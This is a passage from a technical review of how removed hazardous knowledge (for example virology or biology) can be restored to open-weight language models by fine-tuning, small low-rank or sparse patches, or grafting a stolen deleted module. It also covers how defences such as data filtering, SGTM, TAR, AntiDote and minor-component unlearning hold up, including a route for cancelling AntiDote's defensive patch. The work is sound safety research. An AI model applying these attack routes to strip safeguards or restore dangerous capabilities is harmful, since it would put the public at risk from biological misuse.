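Roland and colleagues used low-rank patches to teach a filtered model its four missing domains, which is the best evidence that a small addition can supply knowledge of a domain the model never learned. They kept the filtered model frozen and mixed general text into each patch's training so that the model would not get worse at everything else.

These patches were much larger than the one in the forum proposal. In the runs at different model sizes, Roland and colleagues gave each patch a tenth as many parameters as the model's MLPs. For the 800-million-parameter model, that is about 49 million parameters, or 6,000 times as many as in the OLMo row. A patch of that size has room for a large body of facts, while the row does not.

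The text was again the main expense. By a common estimate, training takes six operations per parameter per token, so one pass through the 40 million tokens for a domain takes about $2\times10^{17}$ operations for this model. A single data-centre GPU can do that in minutes, or somewhat longer with the general text mixed in.

Roland and colleagues warn that their set-up favors low-rank patches, because each domain had little text and the model read it only once. They cite earlier work that found such patches less competitive in longer training. That is a drawback for a developer who wants the best possible virology model, but probably not for an attacker who has little text. Running all four patches at once made the model worse in every domain, so an attacker who wanted two domains would do better to train one patch on both.

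### The deleted module as a ready-made graft

An attacker who obtained the deleted parameters would need no training text. When Roland and colleagues scaled a single module's output from zero to full strength, performance in its domain recovered to the level of a normally trained model, and performance on general text stayed the same. The public model would be missing exactly this module, which would work with it because the two had been trained together. At 16 bits per parameter, a module with 49.2 million parameters is 98 megabytes.

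This graft takes the fewest resources of any in these experiments, but the attacker has to steal the module. A developer who never intends to use the module can destroy it, while one who sells virology capabilities to vetted laboratories has to keep and guard it, and its file is much smaller than the whole model and therefore easier to copy out. Roland and colleagues don't know how instruction-tuning interacts with the separation. If the developer trains the public copy further after removing the module, the old module may not work as well with it.

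The weights deleted in SGTM would fill only about 8 megabytes, but with the standard settings they would be of little use to a thief. Shilov and colleagues found that even before deletion, their model was only as good at biology as a normal model trained with 15 per cent of the computation. They made a more capable version by enlarging the forget part and letting biology text update the embeddings and the MLPs' down-projections. That version matched a normal model trained with 70 per cent of the computation before deletion and 12 per cent afterwards, compared with 1 per cent after deletion under the standard settings. The changes therefore make the full model more useful to trusted customers, but they also make the deleted weights more worth stealing.

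### Models that never read the texts

The models in these deletion experiments were small and answered no questions about dangerous biology. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested filtering alone at a more realistic size, training several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. Their strong filter dropped every document that contained at least two terms from a list of 6,178, such as "filoviruses" and "viral assembly". This removed 8 to 9 per cent of the documents.

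The test used the biology questions in WMDP, except for 405 that three other models could answer from the options alone. The unfiltered model scored 43 per cent and the strongly filtered one 35 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. Filtering therefore removed only about half of the unfiltered model's fairly small lead over guessing. On a harder version, in which the model never sees the options side by side, the filtered models did no better than chance and the unfiltered one scored 36 per cent.

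O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models for up to 10,000 steps on papers about the removed subject, a total of 305 million tokens over two passes through the papers. For comparison, they also attacked unfiltered models protected by circuit breaking, a method that trains a model to scramble its hidden states on harmful text. The filtered models were more than ten times as resistant, according to the researchers. Others have since challenged this result, as the next section explains.

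Two of the four attack runs trained all the parameters, and the other two trained low-rank patches. The patch runs come close to testing a small patch on a model that never learned the topic, but O'Brien and colleagues report only the average and spread of the four runs. If both patches had succeeded completely while full training achieved nothing, the average would have risen halfway to full recovery. That would be hard to reconcile with the resistance they describe, so a large advantage for low-rank patches seems unlikely. There could still be a moderate advantage that isn't visible in the average.

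Another of their tests distinguishes more clearly between restoring access to knowledge and teaching it. They fine-tuned the models in the same way on ordinary Wikipedia text, which could restore access to suppressed knowledge but could hardly teach virology. Circuit breaking soon stopped working, but the filtered models' scores on dangerous biology did not change, as one would expect if they had no hidden knowledge to recover.

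O'Brien and colleagues also tried an intervention that does not change the weights. They learned a set of changes to the hidden state at five layers, using just 32 questions, and applied the same changes to every new question. This worked surprisingly well on the filtered models in multiple-choice tests but failed when the answer options were not listed. The researchers suspect that the models had learned tricks for multiple-choice tests. A claim that a small patch restored knowledge of a deleted domain would therefore also need testing on questions without listed options.

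### The cost of text, and text in the prompt

O'Brien and colleagues don't consider 10,000 steps a high barrier. Anyone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning can probably run several thousand, and their own attacks took about 17 hours on two GPUs. They put more hope in the text being hard to get. WMDP's developers reported spending over $200,000 on its datasets and questions, and O'Brien and colleagues guess that a good fine-tuning set could cost an attacker tens of thousands. WMDP is a fairly harmless substitute for dangerous material, which may be harder to assemble. But a fine-tuning set need not be made as carefully as a benchmark, and they say the link between the effort put into such a set and its effect on a model is poorly understood.

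O'Brien and colleagues tested how well the models could answer from a text in the prompt. With help from an Anthropic model, they wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and asked each question with and without the abstract. The filtered models answered well when given the abstract. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model largely prevented it from answering this way, but no defence withstood fine-tuning and supplied text together. Shilov and colleagues expect SGTM to have the same weakness.

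How much this helps an attacker depends on the task. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right paper can also read it. A model that only repeats the paper therefore adds little. It adds more if it can combine several papers or correct a misunderstanding, but their questions were each written from one abstract and do not test either ability.

### What a direct test would take

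Neither Shilov and colleagues nor O'Brien and colleagues trained a sparse patch, so their results bear on the forum proposal only indirectly. In July 2026, Roland and colleagues described their work on deletion as preliminary and said that Anthropic, the company most closely involved, had not applied it to its production models.

A direct test would probably not need the GPU cluster that the forum author lacked. Shilov and colleagues have published their code, and training their 254-million-parameter model takes about $8\times10^{18}$ operations by the same estimate as before. At the GPU speed that O'Brien and colleagues measured, that is about four hours on one H100, or perhaps a day if a small model runs less efficiently. A second run would supply the filtered model. The experimenter could then train the same row patch on both models, using the same biology text and no teacher, and compare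 how far the loss falls. The first few dozen steps would be the most interesting, because that is when the deleted model recovered faster than the weakly filtered one under full training.

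## Theories of what makes recovery fast or slow

The attacks described so far took anywhere from a few training steps to several hundred. Researchers have offered three explanations for the difference. The speed of recovery may depend on how much information about the topic remains in the model, on how far the removal moved the weights, or on the shape of the loss around the released weights, which determines how much one training step can achieve. All three are meant to explain the number of training steps, while the forum proposal is about the number of trained parameters, which may depend on different factors.

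### How much information remains

If a model holds no information about a topic, it seems natural to expect that an attacker will need a long time to put the topic back. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, argue that this doesn't follow. They measure information as mutual information:

$$I(Y;Z)=H(Y)-H(Y\mid Z)$$

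$H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about $Y$ in bits, and $H(Y\mid Z)$ is the uncertainty left for someone who knows $Z$. If $Y$ is the answer to a question with four equally likely options, $H(Y)$ is 2 bits. A hidden state $Z$ that rules out two of the options leaves 1 bit, so the mutual information is 1 bit. The mutual information is zero if $Z$ doesn't help predict $Y$.

Rosati and colleagues apply this measure in two ways. For data filtering, they calculate the mutual information between a particular collection of harmful texts and the trained weights, which is zero if the texts were never used in training. For capability removal, they calculate the mutual information between the correct answers and the model's internal representation, which is zero if nobody could use that representation to answer better than chance.

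Recovery time is the first training step at which the loss on the attacker's data falls to a chosen level $\epsilon$:

$$\tau^{\epsilon}=\min\{t:\mathcal{L}(\theta_t)\le\epsilon\}$$

Recovery time depends on which parameters the attacker trains, the optimiser and the learning rate. It is unclear whether zero mutual information guarantees a long recovery time.

It doesn't, because two models can compute the same function and still learn at different speeds. Take a network whose output is $abx$. With $a=b=1$ the output is $x$, and with $a=10$ and $b=0.1$ it is also $x$, so the two versions contain the same information by any measure based on their outputs. But gradient descent changes $a$ in proportion to $b$, and $b$ in proportion to $a$. If $G$ is the slope of the loss with respect to the product $ab$, one small step with learning rate $\eta$ changes the product by about

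$$-\eta\,(a^2+b^2)\,G$$

This is $-2\eta G$ for the first version and about $-100\eta G$ for the second, so the second moves 50 times as far per step. Large language models allow similar rewrites, which require no data or training. An attacker can choose whichever version learns fastest, so a guarantee based on information alone must hold for that version too.

### Recovery in one step

Rosati and colleagues also construct a model that has lost all information about the answers and recovers in a single step. The input $X$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, the correct answer $Y$ is equal to $X$, and the model outputs $aX$. The developer releases it with $a=0$. The output is then always 0, so $I(Y;Z)=0$. Since $X^2=1$, the squared loss is the same for every example:

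$$\mathcal{L}(a)=\tfrac12(aX-X)^2=\tfrac12(a-1)^2$$

The loss has a slope of $-1$ at $a=0$, so one step of gradient descent with a learning rate of 1 moves $a$ from 0 to 1, where the loss is zero.

The proof is sound, but the lost capability is tiny. The input already contains the answer, and the attacker only has to learn one bit from the data, which is whether to copy the answer or reverse its sign. The example is a good model of removing a rule while leaving intact what the rule depends on, but a poor model of removing thousands of unrelated facts, since no single number could restore those.

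Recovery can depend heavily on how the developer removes the capability. Suppose a model outputs $abX$, where $a$ and $b$ are trainable parameters. The developer can silence it with $a=0$ and $b=1$, or with both at 0. Gradient descent recovers from the first case in one step but never from the second, because each parameter's gradient is proportional to the other parameter, and both gradients are 0 when both parameters are. SGTM's deleted units are in the second case, so fine-tuning alone cannot revive them.

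Even a model that retains the information may not show it. In another construction, a model with one parameter trains once on a harmful example, whose label $Y$ is $+1$ or $-1$, and then on many harmless examples that pull the parameter back towards zero. With a learning rate of 0.1 and 100 harmless steps, the parameter ends at about $0.0000027\,Y$. The output is nearly zero, but its sign still gives the label. Ordinary fine-tuning takes almost as long to recover the label as it would if the model had never seen the example, but multiplying the output by a large number would reveal it immediately. A patch with one number could do this without any training text on the topic, so slow recovery under fine-tuning doesn't rule out a quick bypass.

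The paper's closest experiment to a small patch trained only 4,096 numbers, half as many as the OLMo row. Rosati and colleagues attached a small classifier to a frozen language model, Pythia-160M, and trained the classifier to sort news stories into four topics. They then zeroed a 64-by-64 matrix in the middle of the classifier, so that it gave the same output for every story. Retraining that matrix alone brought accuracy above 70 per cent, usually after a single step on 64 stories. When they shrank the signal entering the matrix to a fiftieth of its size, passing 70 per cent took about 306 steps, and at smaller sizes it took more than the 500 steps they allowed. Raising the learning rate to compensate would have restored the original speed exactly.

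The mutual information at the classifier's output was zero, but this measure overstates how much the classifier had lost because it doesn't account for what the surrounding weights hold. The layers on either side of the deleted matrix had already learned the task and stayed in place, so the patch reconnected two trained parts. A patch might do the same in a model where unlearning had suppressed the knowledge.

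### The filtered model again

Rosati and colleagues then tested the filtered model from *Deep Ignorance*, which O'Brien and colleagues had found to resist fine-tuning. They rewrote some of its weights so that it learned faster, without changing its outputs, and rewrote the unfiltered model so that it learned more slowly. They fine-tuned each version on 1,173 biology questions from WMDP and tested it on another 100:

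| Model | Accuracy on training questions | Accuracy on new questions | Updates to reach 60% in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, as released | 68.9% | 60.0% | 125 |
| Unfiltered, slowed | 61.5% | 42.7% | 225 |
| Filtered, as released | 58.5% | 45.3% | 150 |
| Filtered, sped up | 69.3% | 54.0% | 125 |

As released, the filtered model learned more slowly than the unfiltered model. After the rewrite, it matched the unfiltered model on the training questions and closed more than half of the gap on the new ones. The slowed unfiltered model did worse than the filtered one on new questions, although its training data included all the dangerous text.

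This is good evidence that differences in recovery speed can come from how the weights are scaled, but weaker evidence that filtering achieves nothing. The test used three runs that differed only in the order of the questions, and each stopped after 293 updates. All used plain gradient descent at one learning rate. The same rewrite may have a different effect under Adam, which rescales the updates. O'Brien and colleagues' attack was also much longer and used scientific papers.

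The comparison is also lopsided, because Rosati and colleagues never sped up the unfiltered model. By their own argument, a fair test would compare both models at their fastest, and the gap might then reappear. Another problem is that they used the full WMDP biology set of 1,273 questions, including the 405 that O'Brien and colleagues had left out as guessable from the options.

In their introduction, Rosati and colleagues call the original result an artefact of how the model's weights are written. Later they limit the conclusion to the runs and training budget they tested, and the data support no broader claim. O'Brien and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply.

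*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, suggests that the learning rate matters a great deal. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned the filtered model and aimed for 60 per cent accuracy on the WMDP biology questions. The model had reached only 48 per cent after 510 steps at one learning rate, but it passed 60 per cent after about 126 steps at three times that rate. Unlearned Llama models mostly needed between 20 and 66 steps at the higher rate, so the filtered model was still slower, though the comparison is rough because the base models differ.

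### Two tests of the information account

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, pretrained models of up to 1 billion parameters on web text from which they had filtered medical documents. For some models, they also took one step of gradient ascent on a quarter of the removed text every 50 training steps. They then measured how much medical text an attacker needed to bring each model's loss on PubMed articles down to that of an unfiltered model. The amounts differed widely even when the attacker used the best learning rate and schedule for each model.

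At the largest size, the filtered model needed 0.10 million tokens to recover, and a filtered model further treated with RMU needed 0.15 million. The model that had gradient ascent during pretraining needed 2.09 million, about 20 times as many as filtering alone. This is hard to explain with the information account, because the slower model had more information about the removed documents. Its weights were updated in response to those documents during training, while the filtered model never trained on them.

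A hundred thousand tokens is roughly the length of a novel, too little to teach a model much medicine. Part of the fall in loss probably came from adapting to the style of PubMed, so the loss may be a poor measure of medical knowledge here. On medical questions, though, the model with gradient ascent still scored below the filtered one at the end of a longer attack.

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports contrary evidence from models trained on protein sequences. It compares how closely filtered and unfiltered models' protein rankings match laboratory measurements. On viral proteins, the filtered model's rank correlation was 0.116 lower, and it was still 0.063 lower after both models had the same fine-tuning. Only further training on the withheld sequences left no measurable gap. The missing data evidently contained information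 that the fine-tuning set lacked, which the model could not make up for by learning quickly.

### How far the weights moved

Unlearned models may also recover quickly because unlearning barely changes them. Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025), in *From Dormant to Deleted*, tested this on image classifiers small enough to retrain from scratch without the forgotten examples, which gave them an exact version of the model that had never learned those examples.

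In their main experiment, Siddiqui and colleagues took a network trained to sort 50,000 small pictures into ten classes and made it unlearn 500 unusual pictures of aeroplanes. They chose unusual ones because a network classifies ordinary aeroplanes correctly even if it has never seen those particular pictures. Unlearning lowered accuracy on the 500 pictures to around 50 per cent. They then fine-tuned the network on only the remaining pictures. With several unlearning methods, this raised accuracy on the forgotten pictures to nearly 100 per cent, while a network retrained without those pictures stayed at about 50 per cent.

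The retain set couldn't have taught the network which odd shapes were aeroplanes, or the retrained network would have learned it too. The labels must have survived in the weights. Yoon and colleagues' experiment with fictional authors showed the same pattern, but this experiment has a cleaner control. Fine-tuning on fresh pictures instead of the retain set had a slightly weaker effect, so revisiting the original training data may help return the network to its old solution.

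Siddiqui and colleagues measured the distance between the original weights $\theta_0$ and the unlearned weights $\theta_u$:

$$\lVert\theta_u-\theta_0\rVert_2=\sqrt{\sum_i(\theta_{u,i}-\theta_{0,i})^2}$$

The unlearning methods that were easiest to reverse had moved the weights least, while the most resistant had generally moved them further. A second test mixed the original and unlearned weights in varying proportions. For easily reversed methods, such as SCRUB, every mixture performed about as well as the original and unlearned networks, so the two were in the same valley of low loss. Mixtures of the original and the retrained network performed badly, which indicates a ridge of high loss between them. Distance predicted resistance to reversal better than the presence of a ridge did.

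They also tested the idea by deliberately pushing the weights away. Adding random noise to every weight, then repairing the network on the retain set, made the unlearning much harder to reverse. However, the most resistant networks also had the lowest accuracy on new pictures, so some of the resistance may have come from general damage.

Distance in weight space can't by itself explain slow recovery, because rescaling the weights can change the distance without changing the function. In the toy network $abx$, going from $a=b=1$ to $a=10$ and $b=0.1$ moves the weights by about 9 units and leaves the output the same, but the network then learns faster.

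### Which weights moved

*Distance Is Not Enough* (Chen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) shows that a language model can look robustly unlearned, judged by how far its weights moved and by its lack of recovery, when it has lost hardly any knowledge. Chen, Hsieh and colleagues added random noise to the MLP weights of Qwen2.5-14B, moving them nearly as far as their own unlearning method did. Accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions fell only from 58.3 to 56.2 per cent, and fine-tuning on retain data did not raise it.

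They propose that resistance depends on whether unlearning changed the weights that matter for the forgotten topic and spared those that matter for everything else. For the weight $W_{ij}$, which multiplies input $j$, they compare the typical size of that input on forget text, $x_j^f$, with its size on retain text, $x_j^r$:

$$F_{ij}=|W_{ij}|\,\frac{x_j^f}{x_j^r},\qquad R_{ij}=|W_{ij}|\,\frac{x_j^r}{x_j^f}$$

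$F$ is large for weights that matter mainly for the forgotten topic, and $R$ for those that matter mainly for other text. If $D$ contains the squared change to each weight, the *forget-retain alignment gap* is

$$\text{FRAG}=\cos(F,D)-\cos(R,D)$$

where cos is the cosine similarity. Random noise hits both kinds of weight equally, so the two terms nearly cancel.

The proposed mechanism depends on the gradient for $W_{ij}$, which is proportional to the weight's input. If that input is close to zero on retain text, fine-tuning on retain text can hardly change the weight, so an edit there survives the attack. But as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, the argument weakens when the attacker also has text on the forgotten topic, because that text activates the inputs again.

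They therefore tested the score on 30 unlearned models, against attacks that used both kinds of text. A perfect predictor of resistance would have a rank correlation of −1 with the amount of recovery. The correlation was −0.78 for FRAG and only −0.36 for distance. When they excluded the models made with their own method, these weakened to −0.74 and −0.10.

In Chen and colleagues' averages for individual methods on Llama-3.2-1B, the FRAG score ranks four common training-based methods in exactly the wrong order. RMU scored highest of the four but recovered most, and NPO scored lowest but recovered least. The strong overall correlation must come from the large gap between pruning methods, which set selected weights to zero, and the rest, or from differences between forget sets. Chen and colleagues say that FRAG distinguishes only coarsely among methods that change many weights slightly. *Unlearning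 Needs to be More Selective*, a progress report on a forum, gives the general idea some independent support. It found that limiting updates to avoid disrupting other abilities made unlearning harder to reverse.

### The shape of the loss

The geometric explanation starts from how gradient descent overshoots if the learning rate is too high for the steepest direction. If a loss has a curvature of 100 in one direction and 1 in another, gradient descent diverges in the steep direction at any learning rate above 0.02. At a safe rate of 0.01, each step removes only 1 per cent of the remaining error in the shallow direction, so reducing that error to a hundredth takes about 458 steps. Without the steep direction, a learning rate of 1 would remove the error in one step.

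A standard result for an accelerated form of gradient descent, which Rosati and colleagues use in the earlier paper, combines curvature with distance. On a bowl-shaped loss with maximum curvature $L$, the number of steps that guarantees a loss within $\epsilon$ of the minimum is about

$$k\approx\sqrt{\frac{2L\,\lVert\theta_0-\theta_*\rVert^2}{\epsilon}}$$

Here $\theta_0$ is the released model and $\theta_*$ is the solution the attacker is trying to reach. Doubling the distance between them doubles the number of steps, while doubling the curvature raises it by 41 per cent. A real network's loss isn't shaped like a simple bowl, so the formula gives only a rough idea of how distance and curvature interact.

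Distance from the original model can be a misleading guide to recovery speed, because the attacker needs only some set of weights that performs well, and one may be much closer than the original. Rosati and colleagues argue that pretrained models are already close to good solutions for most tasks, and that earlier attempts to increase the distance by gradient ascent were ineffective. Glarou and Jaggi's results suggest that gradient ascent works better when it is applied throughout pretraining.

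The geometric explanation accounts for more of the evidence than the other two, partly because it includes distance and can describe almost any difference in speed after the fact. It is less useful for guaranteeing slow recovery. Rosati and colleagues prove that an informed attacker can add layers to undo a broad class of defences based on slow convergence, using resources that grow in proportion to the size of the model.

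### What follows for a small patch

None of these experiments varied the size of a patch, so predictions about the forum proposal have to come from the theory. A patch restricts training to a few directions, which has two opposing effects on speed. First, it may avoid the steepest directions. For a sparse patch, the maximum curvature is never higher than in full training, so the attacker can use at least as high a learning rate. This fits Thinking Machines Lab's finding that low-rank patches work best at about ten times the usual rate.

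But a patch receives only part of the gradient. For a small step, the loss falls by roughly the learning rate times the sum of the squared gradients of the trained parameters. If that sum were spread evenly over OLMo-1B, one row of 8,192 numbers would receive 0.0006 per cent of it, and training that row alone would require a learning rate about 156,000 times as high to reduce the loss as much as training the whole model. The OLMo repair probably avoided this problem because the damage was in the trained row, but deleting a topic may not leave the damage in any single row.

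Under the alignment account, the patch also has to multiply inputs that respond to the topic. If unlearning left those inputs intact, a small patch in the right place could work quickly. The distance unlearning moved the weights is a weaker guide to how large a patch is needed, because thousands of small changes can cover the same distance as one large change, which is much easier to reverse with a sparse patch.

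Information does set a minimum size, even though it doesn't set a minimum number of steps. Let $Y$ be the removed facts, $\theta$ the released weights and $\Delta$ the patch. Then

$$I(Y;\theta,\Delta)=I(Y;\theta)+I(Y;\Delta\mid\theta)\le I(Y;\theta)+\text{size of }\Delta\text{ in bits}$$

If the released weights contain nothing about the facts, the patched model can't contain more bits about them than the patch does. Neither reversible rewrites of $\theta$ nor a better optimiser changes this limit. The one-step example is consistent with it, since one parameter can store more than one bit. The earlier estimate of how many facts a patch can hold is based on this limit.

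A limit on steps therefore does not imply a limit on parameters. In the news classifier, the same 4,096 numbers needed one step or more than 500, depending only on the scale of the signal. Conversely, a patch too small for the missing facts will fail however long the attacker trains it. If a patch fails at one learning rate after a few hundred steps, it might be too small, in the wrong place or slow. An experimenter would have to vary the learning rate, location and size separately to find out which.

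## Defences and how they have been tested

Someone who grafts a patch onto a model can choose where it goes, how many parameters it has and how fast it trains. Researchers have mostly designed defences against attackers who fine-tune all the weights for a few hundred steps, and have rarely tested those defences against small patches.

Developers can use filtering, SGTM or GRAM to avoid ever teaching a topic to the part of the model they release. The two main alternatives are to train the model against simulated attacks before release and to make it unlearn the topic in a way that fine-tuning reverses more slowly.

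### TAR: training against simulated fine-tuning

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, introduced TAR (tampering attack resistance). It first scrambles the model's hidden states on hazardous text, much as RMU does. The training program then attacks the model repeatedly. In each of 750 rounds, it fine-tunes a temporary copy for 64 steps and checks at several points how well the copy predicts other hazardous text. It then discards the copy and adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would achieve less. In symbols, it minimises

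$$\lambda_{\text{TR}}\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\big]+\lambda_{\text{retain}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

$\text{attack}(\theta)$ is the weights after a simulated attack, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}$ is low when the attack has failed, and the second term protects performance on other text. TAR calculates the gradient at the attacked weights and applies it to the original ones, as if the attack had only added a constant to them. It does this because tracing exactly how each original weight affects the outcome of 64 training steps would take too much computation.

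Tamirisa and colleagues had more success with an $\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}$ that rewards high entropy than with the more obvious choice of rewarding a high loss on hazardous text. When they rewarded high loss, the model learned to make the attacker's loss explode in the first few steps, and the attack then recovered. High entropy means that the attacked copy spreads its probability almost evenly over all possible next tokens, and by the end of training it did so throughout the 64-step attack.

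They tested the result with 26 attacks on hazardous biology, mostly of 500 steps, and averaged the scores. Guessing gives 25 per cent:

| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | WMDP biology before attack | WMDP biology after attack | General knowledge before attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 70.5% | 70.5% | 67.3% |
| RMU | 31.2% | 64.9% | 65.8% |
| TAR, weaker setting | 29.3% | 39.9% | 62.5% |
| TAR, main setting | 28.1% | 35.2% | 54.7% |

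The main setting lowered the model's general knowledge score by 12.6 points, or about 30 per cent of its margin over random guessing. The average drop across biology, chemistry and cybersecurity was 10.6 points. A developer whose model competes with others would probably find that hard to accept.

An early version of TAR failed against an attack that trained on both ordinary and hazardous text, one after the other. Tamirisa and colleagues added a 64-step version of this attack to the training. Accuracy after the 500-step version then fell from 58.7 to 29.7 per cent (lower is better). The paper is inconsistent about which kind of text came first in the test. The average over all 26 attacks fell from 44.9 to 35.2 per cent. Only two of the 26 were of this type, and they could account for only about 2 points of that drop, so the extra training also helped against other attacks.

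This result is encouraging if the developer can predict how people will attack the model. TAR's developers did not try to predict attacks that use small patches. Every attack they simulated changed all the weights, as did 24 of the 26 test attacks. The other two trained low-rank patches of rank 16, which have about 42 million numbers for this model, 5,000 times as many as in the OLMo row. Tamirisa and colleagues report that resistance to these patches varied, and they tested no sparse patches.

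In one failed 1,000-step attack, the loss on hazardous text never fell below 7, which corresponds to a perplexity of about 1,100. That is about as bad as Llama-7B without its super weight, although the two were measured on different texts. General knowledge was also low after failed attacks, so fine-tuning on hazardous text seems to break a TAR model. Fine-tuning on economics worked normally. Tamirisa and colleagues consider the breakage the attacker's problem, but they acknowledge that it could also hurt honest users whose data includes the forbidden topic.

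A patch might avoid triggering the collapse or repair it afterwards. In the OLMo experiment, a small patch trained with a teacher undid a collapse this deep. An attacker could use the unattacked TAR model as a teacher for ordinary text, but nobody seems to have tried this.

### AntiDote: training against generated patches

Of the published defences, *AntiDote* (Sanyal, Ray and Mandal, AAAI 2026) comes closest to a defence against grafts. It replaces TAR's simulated fine-tuning with a hypernetwork, which is a neural network that outputs weights for another network. The hypernetwork acts as the attacker by generating low-rank patches, and the model being protected acts as the defender.

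A round of the game starts with a harmful prompt and two prepared replies, one safe and one harmful. The model reads the prompt, and the hypernetwork receives the internal values at a chosen layer. From these it produces two thin matrices, whose product the training program adds to that layer's weights. The score depends on which reply the patched model considers more likely:

$$d=\log p_{\text{patched}}(y_{\text{safe}}\mid x)-\log p_{\text{patched}}(y_{\text{harmful}}\mid x)$$

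The attacker and defender then take turns. While the defender stays frozen, the hypernetwork trains to maximise $\log\sigma(-d)$, which pushes $d$ down. Then the hypernetwork stays frozen and the defender trains to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{safe}}=-\log\sigma(d)$$

with the patch still in place. If $d=2$, the safe reply is about seven times as likely as the harmful one and the loss is 0.13. A patch that lowers $d$ to $-2$ raises the loss to 2.13, and the defender has to find weights that bring it down again despite the patch. As the defender improves, the hypernetwork has to learn new patches.

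To preserve general ability, the defender also trains the model on ordinary instructions and mathematics. During this training, the defender removes the patch and penalises outputs that differ from the base model's. Sanyal and colleagues argue that keeping the two objectives separate stops the attack from distorting what the model learns about ordinary tasks.

The hypernetwork writes a patch in one pass, whereas TAR runs 64 training steps. The gradient can also flow through the patch to the defender without TAR's approximation. The whole procedure ran on three A6000 GPUs.

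Sanyal and colleagues tested ten models with 0.6 to 27 billion parameters by fine-tuning them on data in which one example in five was harmful. They used a classifier to measure the share of replies to harmful prompts that were unsafe. The average share was 38.6 per cent with ordinary safety training, 29.0 with TAR, 9.6 with Booster (an earlier defence that penalises harmful gradients) and 7.4 with AntiDote. Accuracy on ordinary tasks was higher with AntiDote than with ordinary training in nine of the ten models. AntiDote's lead over Booster is small, and on one model, Aya-8B, Booster did slightly better.

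The researchers also ran 52 red-teaming attacks, including adversarial prompts, manipulation of hidden states and changes to the weights. AntiDote did well against most of them. Booster and TAR did slightly better than AntiDote against prompts that bury a harmful request among harmless instructions, perhaps because AntiDote's hypernetwork looks for unusual internal values and these prompts make the values look normal.

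AntiDote protects refusals rather than capability removal. The defended model keeps its dangerous knowledge and is only trained to keep favouring the safe reply. To defend capability removal, the game would have to score patches on whether they make the model answer hazardous questions correctly. If the knowledge were really gone, the hypernetwork would have to learn the missing facts to write them into its patches, so the developer would be training a separate network in the dangerous subject.

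The patches also differ from those in the forum proposal. The hypernetwork generates a new patch for each prompt in a single pass, while a grafter trains one patch over many steps and uses it for every prompt. Resistance to one kind may not carry over to the other. The paper's main text doesn't specify whether the fine-tuning attacks trained all the weights or low-rank patches, and it describes no test with sparse patches.

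There is a further weakness that Sanyal and colleagues don't discuss. Their defender is itself a low-rank patch of rank 16. If $D$ is the change it makes to a weight matrix, then $-D$ is also a patch of rank 16, and adding it restores the undefended model exactly:

$$(W+D)+(-D)=W$$

Anyone who has the original weights can calculate $D$ by subtraction, and for the ten models in the tests those weights are public. A developer can prevent this by releasing only the defended version. The cancelling patch still exists, but an attacker would have to find it, or another that works as well, by training.

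### Unlearning along minor components

A different group of defences changes the unlearning itself. In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied how unlearning changes a model's internal values and which of those changes fine-tuning reverses. They used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the values vary most from token to token. Standard unlearning methods mainly changed the few dominant components that accounted for most of the variation, and fine-tuning often reversed over 90 per cent of that change. Changes along the many minor components were smaller but lasted better.

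Their theory treats the network as roughly linear near its current weights. If $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance along component $k$, then after $T$ retraining steps the recovered share of the change is about

$$1-e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T}$$

where $c$ is a constant. Suppose that ten steps recover 99 per cent of the change along one component. Along another with a hundredth of the variance, the same ten steps recover only 4.5 per cent, and reaching 99 per cent takes 1,000 steps. This is the same effect as the shallow direction in the earlier curvature example. Xiao and colleagues also argue that dominant components carry features common to many texts, so almost any related text helps to restore them, while minor components carry details specific to particular examples.

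Their method, minor component unlearning (MCU), therefore removes the average direction and the strongest components from the internal values $h$ before calculating the unlearning loss:

$$\mathcal{P}_\perp(h)=h-\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\langle h,v_k\rangle\,v_k$$

Here $v_0$ is the average direction and the other $v_k$ are the strongest components. The optimiser can then lower the loss mainly by changing what remains. For cybersecurity, Xiao and colleagues removed 32 of 4,096 directions.

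The researchers unlearned a set of facts, then attacked the model by retraining it on 80 per cent of them for 100 passes and testing it on the other 20 per cent. They had chosen facts that reveal very little about one another, so retraining on some of them could hardly teach the model the rest. The table shows results for WMDP's cybersecurity questions. MLP Breaking is an unlearning method that pushes the MLP outputs away from their original directions. CIR is an earlier technique that filters dominant components out of the gradient, and SAM looks for weights where small changes hardly affect the loss.

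| Llama-3.1-8B | After unlearning | After retraining | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 57.6% | – | 65.1% |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3% | 55.8% | 61.8% |
| MLP Breaking + MCU | 26.0% | 52.0% | 60.4% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 20.2% | 37.2% | 65.0% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 25.9% | 31.6% | 64.7% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + SAM | 26.2% | 28.5% | 65.3% |

CIR accounts for most of the improvement and MCU for a smaller part. On these questions, SAM combined with CIR did even better, but on biology the combination with MCU was best, at 26.4 per cent after retraining. General-knowledge scores hardly fell, which is a clear advantage over TAR. The cybersecurity test set has only about 41 questions, so differences of a few points are uncertain.

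A control experiment supports the explanation. Removing 32 random directions instead of the strongest ones left accuracy after retraining at 37.6 per cent, about the same as without MCU, so the choice of directions evidently matters.

Xiao and colleagues also tested an attacker who has the original model and trains the unlearned one to reproduce its MLP activations. They call this a strictly stronger threat, but with MCU it recovered less cybersecurity knowledge than ordinary retraining (28.7 against 31.6 per cent). It may therefore not have been a very good attack.

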